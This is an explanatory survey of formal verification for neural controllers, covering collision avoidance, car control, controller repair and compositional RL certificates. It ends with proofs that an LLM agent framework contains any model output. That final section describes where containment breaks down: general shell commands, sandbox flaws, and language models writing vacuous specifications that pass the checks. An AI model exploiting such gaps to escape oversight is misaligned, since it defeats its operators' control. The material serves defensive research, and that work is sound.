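ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them to climb or descend. The main study, by Teuber and colleagues, tested VerticalCAS, an open-source imitation of ACAS X. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes VerticalCAS as highly simplified and loosely based on an early prototype, so Teuber and colleagues' results are not direct evidence about the equipment in real aircraft.

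VerticalCAS chooses among nine advisories to avoid near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The previous advisory determines which network it uses. Each network has 270 units, in six layers of 45, and these were the largest networks in the study. Jeannin and others had already proved that an envelope for this problem was safe, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse that envelope and its invariant.

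The check covered all intruders in level flight, with a height difference of up to 8,000 feet, 6 to 40 seconds until the conflict, and the pilot's own aircraft moving vertically at up to 100 feet per second. The queries had up to 112 distinct conditions. Splitting one query in the ordinary way could have produced 39 trillion cases, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Hours to first | Hours in total |
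|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 0.04 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 0.08 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 0.97 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 0.36 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 1.39 | 3.66 |
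| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 0.53 | 4.45 |

For the six unsafe networks, the tool listed every unsafe region, so engineers can use the list to find where to retrain or override each network. The number of regions doesn't show how much of the input space is unsafe, because regions differ in size.

An action outside the envelope does not necessarily lead to a collision, but Teuber and colleagues give an example of a near-collision for each of the six networks. In one, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network's next advisory is to descend at that rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Every state in the invariant still allows a safe course, so the near-collision was avoidable.

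The two positive results also have limits. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found near-collisions for these two networks as well. The study left out the advisory "clear of conflict", which means there is no threat at present. The proofs therefore don't cover cases where a network issues this advisory wrongly, which seems to me as serious a failure as bad advice.

In earlier work on the same family of networks, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) verified VerticalCAS as safe by following the aircraft forward in time. They then relaxed the limits on the aircraft's acceleration until the guarantee failed. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with VerSAILLE's, because their analysis covers the states the aircraft can reach from its starting states, whereas VerSAILLE checks every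 state in the invariant, including some that the networks might never steer into. Julian, Sharma and colleagues had also found counterexamples, but only at individual points and with approximations made by hand.

Another of Teuber and colleagues' experiments shows, like the windy line example, how far testing can mislead. They trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. When they tried to prove it safe, they found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. They had drawn the gusts at random in both training and testing, and the dangerous sequences were so unlikely that they never came up.

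### A car that passed a thousand tests

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a highway simulator that other researchers had published with a written specification. The car in front may brake or accelerate at any time, and the network's car can rely only on a minimum braking force. When the network's car is behind, the invariant requires that if both cars brake now, the front one as hard as possible and the rear one as weakly as the specification allows, they stop without touching. Suppose both brake at 5 m/s² and each is 5 metres long. A car doing 30 m/s behind one doing 20 m/s must then be more than 90 − 40 + 5 = 55 metres behind it, measured from centre to centre.

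The envelope chooses an acceleration, but the network produces three numbers, and the software around it brakes, idles or accelerates depending on which is largest. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second envelope with the network's interface. It picks three arbitrary numbers, chooses an acceleration based on which is largest, and continues only if the safety conditions permit that acceleration. By their refinement lemma, the whole system with the second envelope refines the system with the original one, ignoring the three extra variables. KeYmaera X checked the lemma and the safety proofs, so the guarantee extends to any network whose choices always meet the safety conditions.

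Neither trained network always stayed within the safe range of actions. For the first, the solver found 14,917 regions with violations. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the default traffic and 3,593 when the front car braked hard. Braking could have prevented all 538. Drivers in the default traffic rarely do this, so training had not prepared the network for hard braking by the car in front. In a separate test, the front car braked hard while the network's car had only its minimum braking force, and the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

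For the second network, the researchers made emergency braking common during training and started most runs inside the invariant. This network had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking front car, but the solver still found 11,059 regions with violations. These led to 4,852 crashes in the default traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car.

A perfect score in 1,000 random tests is consistent with a crash rate of up to about 0.3%, since a system with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This bound applies only to traffic like that in the test. The search found thousands of crashes because it targeted bad starting states instead of typical ones.

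A few of these crashes were not caused by the network. In 181 of the default cases and 40 of the others, the car crashed even when it braked at once, which the proof rules out. The simulator moves the cars in small steps. With smaller steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network caused remained.

The simulator also differed from its specification. In the agents supplied with it, "brake" lowered the target speed by one step, so a car doing 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" by speeding up to 15. Prebet and colleagues had to change the set of actions before their proof applied. They decided the specification was right and the simulator wrong, but admit that this won't always be clear. The proof doesn't show whether the specification or the simulator is closer to real driving.

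The ModelPlex formula can also guard a network that fails the check. Before each action, software tests whether the action is within the envelope. If it isn't, the software either brakes or takes the network's next-best permitted action. With such a guard, the first network did not crash in the runs where the front car braked, and its average score in those runs rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

This is awkward for network verification because anyone who has the envelope can build the guard, which takes less work than a proof about the network and works for networks of any size. Prebet and colleagues reply that a verified network can run without a monitor, and that some systems have no obvious fallback action. Those are real advantages, but no network in the car study was proved safe. The attempts at a proof did identify faults in the networks.

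### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining on the failures worked for the cruise control, but it changes the whole network and can introduce new failures elsewhere. Blocking the last bad action may come too late, because a car that is already going too fast has no good action left. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed proof to find how far back to intervene.

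The ReachECO method works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one action in each. It follows boxes of possible states forward until one might become unsafe, then looks for a different action at that step. If no action works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves a safe action available in every box the system might reach next, and so on. In this search, the choice of action is angelic and the choice of resulting box is demonic.

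Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver must find one assignment that satisfies all of them. ReachECO also records the states it has shown to be lost. The shrinking procedure on the windy line would remove all such states under an angelic policy, but ReachECO computes only the ones it encounters.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe under their model, and that the procedure always stops, although it may stop without an answer. They tested it on the same cruise-control problem. Given only that a gap below zero is a crash, it repaired all five controllers so that they stay safe for unlimited time. It considered full braking as the only alternative action and took 19 seconds on average. Given the exact set of lost states, it took 2 seconds.

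Repeated retraining with Teuber and colleagues' solver also needed that set and took about 1,760 seconds. It changed 48% of the controllers' behaviour, compared with 8% for the other method, although the two methods worked on different types of controller. Fine-tuning without the set produced no controller that was safe even in tests.

In another task, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the verifier could not certify it. ReachECO changed its action in 39 cells, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether those cells contained rare failures or whether the verifier's approximations were too rough. This may not matter much for a safety case, since the changes were small. The method has so far handled only systems with few state variables, and the calculations that bound the system's motion were written separately for each task.

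### When there is no envelope

VerSAILLE can only be as good as the envelope it starts from. The cruise control's envelope needs two physical variables and a simple formula for braking distance, while the aircraft study took its envelope from a separate research project. Someone has to find an envelope for each new machine, but this step is becoming easier to automate.

The angelic calculation for the windy line showed which moves were acceptable at each position, and that list is an envelope. *CESAR* (2023) computes envelopes for programs with differential equations. Given a train that can accelerate or brake, it works out that braking is always safe and how much track must be left for the train to accelerate safely. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, extend this to games in which the controller is the angel and the environment is the demon.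 They work backward from the goal and attach to each decision a formula for the states from which the controller can still win. They prove that a most permissive envelope always exists, though their algorithm may return a smaller one.

Loops and complicated differential equations still require someone to guess an invariant. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026), a language model guesses the invariants and a prover checks them. In one problem, a forest department can add predators and prey at unpredictable intervals and must keep both populations above a minimum. The model proposed topping up both to the level at which they balance each other, which works only if neither starts above that level. The system found proofs for all five test problems and envelopes for four. It took 47 minutes to find one proof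 that had taken a human expert three days.

Another option is to train the controller together with a certificate instead of using an envelope. Li and colleagues describe how to do this with a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Because V can only fall, any set of states where V is at most some constant c is an invariant, as long as the set lies inside the region where the verifier checked these conditions. Training therefore produces the invariant that a person would otherwise have to invent, and the verifier checks it.

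All these methods need a model of the physics. If nobody can write one down, engineers can train a network to predict the next state and prove properties of that network. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2025) computes sets of states in which, according to such a network, some safe action always exists. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) looks for the largest such set when a network describes part of the motion. The proofs then apply to the learned model, so the accuracy of its predictions becomes part of the trusted base. A bound on the prediction errors would help, but a bound based on measurements is a statistical claim about the measured conditions.

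A missing list of variables is a more serious problem than a missing envelope, because all of these methods need quantities such as a gap and a speed. Ordinary software keeps exact records of some things an email agent can affect, such as which files it has opened and how much money it has spent, and an envelope can limit those. But nobody has a variable for whether a reply is misleading, so no envelope of this kind can forbid misleading replies.

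## Training separate policies for the parts of a task

An envelope limits each action a network takes, but it doesn't divide a long task into parts. If a single network steers a robot across a building, the system has no condition like the M that separated the tank's controller from its pipes, so a proof has to cover the whole trip at once. Several research groups have therefore split such tasks into subtasks, each with a region where it starts and a region where it should end, and trained a separate policy for each one.

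### Repairing a specification that a policy cannot learn

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, start from a task written in SpectRL, a specification language for reinforcement learning (training policies by trial and error with rewards). A SpectRL task can require the agent to reach a region, stay within a safe set on the way, do one thing after another, or do either of two things. Any such task can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are regions and whose arrows are subtasks. Each subtask is to get from anywhere in one region to somewhere in another without leaving the safe set, and each has its own policy. An arrow is much like a specification statement, except that it also restricts the states in between.

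People often draw the regions badly. In one example, the region halfway to the goal includes a trap that the agent can't leave, so a run can complete the first subtask in a way that makes the second impossible. The researchers' algorithm, AutoSpec, trains a policy for each arrow and estimates its success rate from sample runs. If the rate is below a threshold chosen by the user, AutoSpec tries four changes in order:

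- It shrinks the goal region to the convex hull of the goal states that runs actually reached (the smallest region without dents that contains them). It also removes the area around observed failures from the safe set.
- It splits the subtask in two by adding a waypoint, which is the convex hull of the midpoints of successful runs.
- It shrinks the start region, using a flat boundary to separate starts that led to success from starts that led to failure.
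- It adds a detour through another region that already has an arrow to the goal.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. The new goal region lies inside the old one, and a run that goes through a waypoint or a detour still reaches the goal within the original safe set.

This is weaker than refinement in Back and von Wright's sense. Shrinking a start region strengthens a precondition, which their calculus doesn't allow for a subtask on its own. The shrinking is harmless in the middle of a task because the previous subtask must now end in the smaller region. The first subtask has no predecessor, so there the new specification drops the difficult starts. The theorem also holds for a refined specification that no run can satisfy, like the "miracle" of the refinement calculus. AutoSpec avoids this by retraining after each change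 and measuring whether the success rate has gone up.

The researchers tested most of the changes separately, in a simulated building with nine rooms.

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Shrink the goal region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Shrink the safe set | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy to learn | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
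| The goal is out of reach from some starts | Shrink the start region | 40% | 80% |

The threshold was 99% in all experiments. None of these results reached it, so the experiments apparently kept changes that the published algorithm would have discarded.

In a building with 100 rooms and a choice of routes, the success rate rose from almost zero to about 60%. In buildings with randomised walls and regions, it rose from about 20% to about 60% according to the main text, or 50% according to the appendix. In most of these buildings, one narrow connection caused most of the failures. Policies got through it 10–15% of the time before refinement and 50–70% afterwards. The extra training increased the running time from about 240 seconds to 390.

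### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

AutoSpec's success rates are measurements. An earlier paper with two of the same authors shows how to prove such rates. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train each policy together with a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. This is a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets four conditions:

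- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in the start region.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number greater than 1.
- Until the agent reaches the goal, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount per step (this needs to hold only where V is at most λ).

Since V can't keep falling without becoming negative, the agent eventually either reaches the goal or gets to a state where V is at least λ. The chance of getting to such a state is at most 1/λ, because V starts at 1 or below and falls on average, and a higher chance would put its average above 1. The agent therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ from every state in the start region.

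On the windy line, for example, suppose gusts now push the agent two places and come at random in a quarter of all steps. An agent that always steps back then moves down one place with probability ¾ and up one place with probability ¼. Let the goal be position 0 and the start region positions 1 and 2, with everything from 6 onward unsafe as before. The function V(x) = 2^(x−2) is a certificate, because it is 1 at position 2 and 16 at position 6, and its average after a step is ¾ × ½ + ¼ × 2 = 0.875 times its value before. The agent therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/16, or about 94%. This bound is loose, since the exact figure from position 2 is about 99%. A demonic wind would blow at every step and carry this agent to 6 from either start.

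Žikelić and colleagues also improved the bound by accounting for how long a failure takes. Getting from 2 to 6 takes at least four steps, and each step multiplies V by 0.875 on average, so the risk is at most 0.875⁴/16, or 3.7%.

### Multiplying the guarantees

Suppose a task has five subtasks, and each subtask's goal region lies inside the next one's start region. Suppose also that each subtask's policy succeeds with probability at least 0.98 from every state in its start region. The first policy then reaches the second start region with probability at least 0.98. Wherever in that region the agent arrives, the second policy succeeds with probability at least 0.98, so both succeed with probability at least 0.98². By the same reasoning, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. This is the probabilistic version of the sequence law. The failures don't have to be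 independent, because each bound holds however the agent got to its starting state.

In the 2023 experiment, the agent had to cross nine rooms from one corner to the opposite one while random noise disturbed its movements. A single policy for the whole trip sometimes hit the walls, and the researchers could not verify it. They then divided the trip into subtasks between small squares at the centres of the rooms. The best verified route had three subtasks, with proved success rates of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a guaranteed success rate of at least 33% for the whole route, which is low, but the single policy had no guarantee. The true rate is probably much higher, since none of the plotted runs of the three policies touched a wall.

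Splitting a task into more subtasks does not always give a better bound. On one stretch of two rooms, the method proved a bound of 57.7% for a single policy, but the bounds for separate policies on the two halves were 75.1% and 71.4%, which multiply to only 53.6%. A task with many subtasks also needs a very high bound on each one. Fifty subtasks at 98% each guarantee only 36% overall, and an overall guarantee of 90% would require about 99.8% for each.

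Rates this high used to be difficult to prove. A guarantee of 99.9999% from the simple bound needs a λ of one million, so V has to rise from 1 to a million between the start region and the unsafe states. The verifiers rely on a limit on how steeply V can change, and they work poorly when V is very steep. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of such a function, which only has to rise to about 14. The method consistently verified success rates as high as 99.9999%. At that rate, a task with fifty subtasks would still have a guarantee of 99.995%.

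Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, use a certificate of this family that covers not only reaching a goal once but every property expressible in linear temporal logic, including "visit both offices again and again". Finding these certificates is still the bottleneck, and they write that existing methods scale poorly to large or continuous state spaces. They propose getting the certificate from training itself. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value function, which gives the reward the policy can expect from each state. They prove that if a policy satisfies the property with probability 1, then under a suitable reward and some further conditions, a constant minus the value function is a valid certificate. So far they have tested this only on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the value function exactly.

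### When the product is wrong

The multiplication fails if a policy can end outside the region covered by the next policy's certificate. For example, the first policy might count as successful if it ends anywhere in the doorway, while the second has a certificate only for starting in the middle. The first may then always stop at the edge, and nothing is known about how the second performs from there.

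It also fails if the 98% is an average over starting states. Suppose the second policy always succeeds from 98% of its start region and always fails from the other 2%. A test with evenly spread starts will measure a 98% success rate. But if the first policy always stops in that 2%, the pair never succeeds, even though both measured rates are accurate.

In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. They trained each skill from states in which the previous one had ended successfully. Tested separately, the skills succeeded 97.8%, 94.0% and 98.7% of the time, which would predict 90.7% for the chain, but the chain succeeded 85.8% of the time. Bad handoffs can't explain the whole gap, because reaching, which comes first, also succeeded less often in the chain (95.6%).

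The three rates measured within the chain multiply to 85.8% only because each counts just the runs that the previous skill completed. Anyone who retrains the reaching policy has to measure the other two rates again. A rate that holds from every start state would still apply after the retraining, so one part could be replaced without rechecking the rest.

*BOSS* (2025), a benchmark for long robot tasks, lists three ways to make consecutive policies fit together: training an extra policy to bridge the gap between them, widening the set of states from which the next policy can start, and narrowing the set of states in which the previous policy ends. In refinement calculus terms, the second weakens a precondition and the third strengthens a postcondition.

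*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni et al., 2024) instead estimates where an agent is likely to enter each room and gives statistical guarantees for those entry points. These guarantees are weaker than a guarantee for every state, but they require only a simulator. The supermartingale method requires the equations of motion and the exact distribution of the noise, both of which become part of the trusted base.

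Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, define success as the worst case over all entry states, so any agent that meets a subtask's contract can take over from another. In their test maze, three agents that move like a chess king, knight and rook press plates to open gates. When the king kept failing at one plate, the algorithm switched to another route and later gave some of the king's subtasks to the knight. But they estimate success from sample runs, and they say these estimates are not certified bounds on the worst case. AutoSpec's figure of 60% has the same weakness because it is a product of rates measured over 1,000 runs per subtask.

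### Who chooses the subtasks

People chose the basic plan in all of these experiments. Žikelić and colleagues supplied the squares in the nine rooms, Nouri and colleagues wrote a route for each navigation layout, and Klukas and Neary assume that someone provides the graph of the team's task. AutoSpec automates more of the work, but it can only refine a specification that a user has written, so if the user specified the wrong room as the robot's goal, every refinement will keep that mistake.

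AutoSpec also depends on some runs succeeding. With a training method that spread its effort over all subtasks at once, some arrows in the 100-room building had no successful runs, so AutoSpec had nothing to calculate new regions from.

Like the calculated conditions in the tank example, a waypoint made from the midpoints of successful runs works as an intermediate condition even though it has no name. People can therefore impose structure between policies without understanding how each policy works inside, at least for tasks that divide into regions of a known state space.

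### Models trained as one network

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the growing complexity that made general-purpose robots viable also seems to limit how confident we can be in them. Such a robot may use one large network for everything and receive its current task as an instruction.

In principle, the same method still applies to a single network that takes different instructions. With the instruction to open a drawer, the network is one policy, and with the instruction to pick up a cup, it is another, so each could have its own certificate. The proof doesn't depend on whether the policies share weights. But retraining the network for one instruction can change its behaviour for all the others, so every certificate would need checking again.

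*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates statistical bounds for networks of this kind from sampled tasks and sample runs. Such a bound can cover a network too large for a verifier, but a chain requires a guarantee from every start state, which the bound does not provide.

A single system may also learn to keep track of the stages of a task. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, train one network to predict whether a run will satisfy its specification, and pass that network's internal features to the policy. They could tell from these features which stage the agent had reached. Their theorem shows that an optimal policy can work from such features if the predictions are accurate enough, but it doesn't certify the policy that training produces.

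Defining the regions is probably the main obstacle for large models. The certified examples here have states with only two coordinates, and even AutoSpec's convex hulls assume that a point between two good states is likely to be good too. A language model working through a list of steps carries its earlier output forward, so its state at each handoff includes all the text so far. The next step's start region would have to be a set of texts, and nobody knows how to write down which texts belong in it, just as nobody knows how to write down which images contain a pedestrian.

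## A verified framework around a language model that may output anything

Nobody can write down a useful start region for an agent whose state is a long text, so a proof about such an agent needs conditions on something else, most obviously the actions the agent can take. A language model only produces text. An agentic framework, the ordinary program around the model, reads that text, carries out actions such as opening a file or calling a software tool, and passes the results back. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a framework obeys certain rules while assuming nothing about the model except the type of its output.

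On the windy line, the same assumption did not yield a safety proof, because three unlucky steps could take a demonic policy over the edge. A framework can do better because it can refuse to carry out an action the model outputs.

### The weakest precondition of a guarded step

Suppose an agent may read files only in one folder, its workspace. Let W be the set of paths (file addresses) in the workspace, and L the set of paths the framework has opened so far. The rule is the predicate Q, "every path in L is in W". Each step has two parts:

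- Assign any action whatsoever to a.
- If a is "read p" and p is in W, open the file and add p to L. Otherwise do nothing.

The first part is an arbitrary assignment, or havoc, and stands for the language model. Working backward from Q gives these conditions:

- Before the framework adds p to L, Q must hold and p must be in W.
- Before the test, there are two cases. If the framework permits the action, p is in W already, so only Q remains. If it refuses, nothing changes, so the condition is again Q.
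- Before the arbitrary assignment, Q must hold for every value of a. Since Q doesn't mention a, this is just Q.

So wp(step, Q) = Q: the rule is its own weakest precondition, which makes it an invariant. It holds at the start, when L is empty, and therefore after any number of steps. Without the test, the last condition would be "Q, and p is in W, for every path p", which is false if the computer has any file outside the workspace.

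A language model m can now replace the arbitrary assignment. By the sequence rule, the precondition of the whole step is wp(m, Q). If m returns an action and changes only a, it can't affect whether Q holds, so wp(m, Q) is again Q. If m never returns an action, the framework opens no more files, so the rule still holds. The model's layers and weights don't appear in the result. Every model that returns an action refines the specification a : [true, true], so by the substitution theorem any of them can take its place. The proof holds equally for a model that picks actions at random, an adversarial one, and a later replacement.

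The calculation does need the frame, which lets m change only a. If m had some other way to open files, L would no longer be a complete record, and we could conclude little about the real computer from Q. Moon and Varshney use the term effect exclusivity for the condition that every externally visible effect available to the agent must pass through the framework's typed interface. A bare call to a language model nearly meets this condition because it only returns text. The condition becomes a serious assumption once the agent has tools that run other programs.

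*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) takes a similar approach, leaving the language model unverified and checking that the software around it contains whatever the model does.

### The soundness theorem

A real framework has much more code than one test, so Moon and Varshney describe it twice, as a simple specification machine that defines what should happen and as an implementation machine that follows the structure of the program. In both, each step takes an action from the model, emits an event and moves to a new state. The event is the effect on the outside world, such as "read p", or "nothing" when the framework refuses the action.

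The rules apply to events as well as states. A framework could open a forbidden file, leave it out of the log L, and still keep Q true, so a rule about the log alone is not enough.

Write s –a/e→ s′ for a step of the specification machine from state s to s′, with action a and event e, and t –a/f→ t′ for a step of the implementation machine. The symbol ~ relates states and events of one machine to those of the other. Safe_S and Safe_T are the rules for the two machines. The implementation refines the specification if three conditions hold:

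- **Start.** The initial states match: s₀ ~ t₀.
- **Step.** If s ~ t and the implementation can take a step t –a/f→ t′, then the specification machine can take a step s –a/e→ s′ with the same action, where s′ ~ t′ and e ~ f.
- **Safety.** For every such pair of steps, Safe_S(s, a, e, s′) implies Safe_T(t, a, f, t′).

The theorem also assumes that both machines have some response to every action in every state, and that the specification machine is safe at every step for every sequence of actions. It concludes that every step of every run of the implementation satisfies Safe_T, however the model chooses its actions.

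The proof starts with an arbitrary run of the implementation. The first condition gives a matching initial state of the specification machine, and applying the second repeatedly builds a run of that machine with the same actions. This run is safe because the specification machine is safe for all sequences of actions. By the third condition, each step of the implementation's run is then safe too.

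In the file-reading example, the specification machine could store the set L, while the implementation stores a list with repetitions, a step counter and its current place in a workflow. Two states match if the list and the set contain the same paths, and two events match if they are identical. If "nothing" could also match the event of reading a file outside W, the first two conditions might still hold, but the third would fail because it would match a safe event with an unsafe one.

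### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent as a graph. Each node does some work and emits an action, which determines the edge to follow next. The verified interface has four types of action, and the proof establishes three invariants:

- Every path the agent has read starts with the address of the workspace.
- Every tool it has called is on a list of allowed tools.
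- The number of steps never exceeds a fixed maximum.

The second has the same proof as the file rule, with tools in place of paths. For the third, the framework takes another step only while the count is below the maximum, so adding 1 can't take the count above the maximum.

As far as the researchers know, this is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. Such proofs are rare because writing the two machines and the relation between them takes so much expert work. Here language models did most of that work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs, which the verification tool Dafny checked. The agent's own model appears in Dafny as a method with no body, so the proofs must hold for every value the method's type permits.

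Four runs of this pipeline covered two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. These times don't depend on the size of the agent's language model, because the proof doesn't include any part of the model.

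Dafny also translates the verified code into Python. The guarantee applies to this translation, so anyone who runs the original PocketFlow has to show separately that it behaves the same way. In tests with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, the translated version recorded only permitted events.

The trusted base includes the rules, Dafny and its compiler, effect exclusivity, and the code that turns the model's text into a typed action. The file rule restricts only the characters at the start of a path, so whether it keeps the agent inside a folder depends on how the operating system interprets paths.

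*Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses four methods to verify the small piece of code that decides what an agent framework may let through, and it is unusually explicit about the difference between a model of the framework and the framework itself. Three of the methods examine the same abstract model: one proves the properties for sequential runs, one checks every case up to a fixed size, and one proves the properties for runs of any length. The fourth examines the deployed code, but it covers only a limited number of ways in which concurrent operations can interleave. The work found two real defects that testing had missed.

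### Vacuous specifications

Dafny rejects a bad proof from a language model, but it can't reject a bad specification, which a model could produce by describing what the code already does as the requirement. Moon and Varshney try to prevent this with an information barrier. The model that writes the safety property gets a description of the interface and a template for the rules, but not the implementation. Later stages have access to the code but can't change the property.

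Each specification must also pass three gates before the final check:

- It must be well-formed Dafny.
- The proof must fail after the pipeline strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the supporting lemmas. If it still succeeded, the specification would be demanding too little.
- The proof must fail after a language model inserts a plausible modelling error into it.

Every path passed all three gates in all four runs, but some of the specifications were vacuous.

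The problem arose with the second agent, which may open only documents on an approved list. The template had no fields for documents, only a record of tool calls and a list of allowed tools. Behind the barrier, the model wrote document reads into the record of tool calls and used the approved documents as the allowed tools. The names were wrong, but the property still restricted which documents the agent could open. Without the barrier, the model had access to the code, which had separate fields for documents and tools, and it left the record of tool calls empty. The property "every recorded tool call is on the list" was then true only because no tool calls were recorded, and it did not limit which documents the agent could open.

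The weakest precondition shows why a verifier can't detect this. If no command in the program changes L, every command preserves Q, with or without a test in front of it. The calculation wp(step, Q) = Q is still correct, but it doesn't depend on the refusal. The second and third gates didn't help because they damaged the part of the proof about the framework's general workings, which the result did depend on.

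Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each record in the safety property is non-empty in at least one reachable state. This would catch the document case. It wouldn't catch a rule whose approved list is far too long, because someone still has to get the list right. The barrier also helped here for a reason unrelated to its purpose, but with only two agents, it is hard to know whether it usually would.

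### How independent of alignment is the guarantee?

The paper's subtitle is "AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment", where alignment means, roughly, that a model's aims match those of the people it works for. Moon and Varshney argue that safety methods aimed at the model all rest on some unverified property of its learned behaviour, and that these properties become harder to check as models become more capable. A framework's correctness is a property of ordinary code, so it still holds when the model becomes more capable.

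This is right for the theorem itself, since m dropped out of the calculation. Effect exclusivity is harder to establish, because it is an assumption about everything else on the machine. The paper mentions a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026. It therefore recommends running a verified framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

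The same paper ranks sandboxing below containment verification, on the grounds that people have tested sandboxes without proving them correct. But if the deployed system relies on the sandbox to keep the agent's tools from reaching the disk or the network directly, its guarantee can't be stronger than the sandbox's. The risk may also grow with capability after all, because a more capable model is more likely to find a gap, even though the gap's existence doesn't depend on the model. Hoare's hackers likewise made gaps in ordinary software more likely to be found.

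Adding a general shell command to the interface causes a different problem. Suppose the action "run c" lets the operating system execute any line of text c as a command. Nothing in the proof limits which files the command can open, so it amounts to an arbitrary assignment to L. The condition required before it is "Q holds for every value of L", which is false. The framework must either refuse every command or give up the rule.

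The second option is easy to overlook, because a specification can treat the shell as one more tool. Dafny would prove that every tool call is on the allowed list, since "shell" is on it. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", and conclude that safety depends on how narrow an interface the framework's designer chooses. A narrow interface suits an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds, but it suits a coding agent much less well, because running arbitrary commands is a large part of its job. Even for fixed tools, Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method scales from four types of action to the dozens in a production framework.

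Some rules can't be stated for any interface. A framework can limit whom an agent writes to, how often, and at what length, but, as with control envelopes, nobody has a predicate for whether a message is misleading. The paper explicitly excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation for this reason. If a user acts on false information in a permitted reply, the resulting harm never passes through the interface.

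Nor does the guarantee make the agent useful, since a model that proposes only forbidden actions satisfies all three of PocketFlow's invariants.

### Permission provers

Companies have begun to offer proofs about the rules themselves, separately from the code that enforces them. In September 2026, *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presented a prover for changes to the permissions of long-running agents. The prover is part of OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, and uses Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula.

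The main question is whether an agent's new rules stay within an outer limit, set by an operator, on what the agent may ever do. Z3 looks for a request that the new rules allow and the limit forbids. If it shows that none exists, the new rules imply the limit. Suppose the limit allows an agent to read any of a company's code repositories but not to change them. New rules for reading one repository pass, but they fail if they accidentally also allow changes to it, because the limit forbids those requests.

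Containment works well with the guarded step. If the model may output anything, whatever a framework enforcing the new rules can do, a framework enforcing only the limit can also do, provided that the second already refuses at least one action. The first framework therefore refines the second, and any guarantee proved for the limit still holds. The operator can keep adjusting an agent's permissions within that limit without a new proof.

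The containment proof covers permissions only as the prover models them. According to NVIDIA, a separate supervisor checks the agent's requests while it runs, and the proof doesn't establish that the supervisor interprets the rules the same way. The query also considers one request at a time, so it can't express a rule that involves two, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file".

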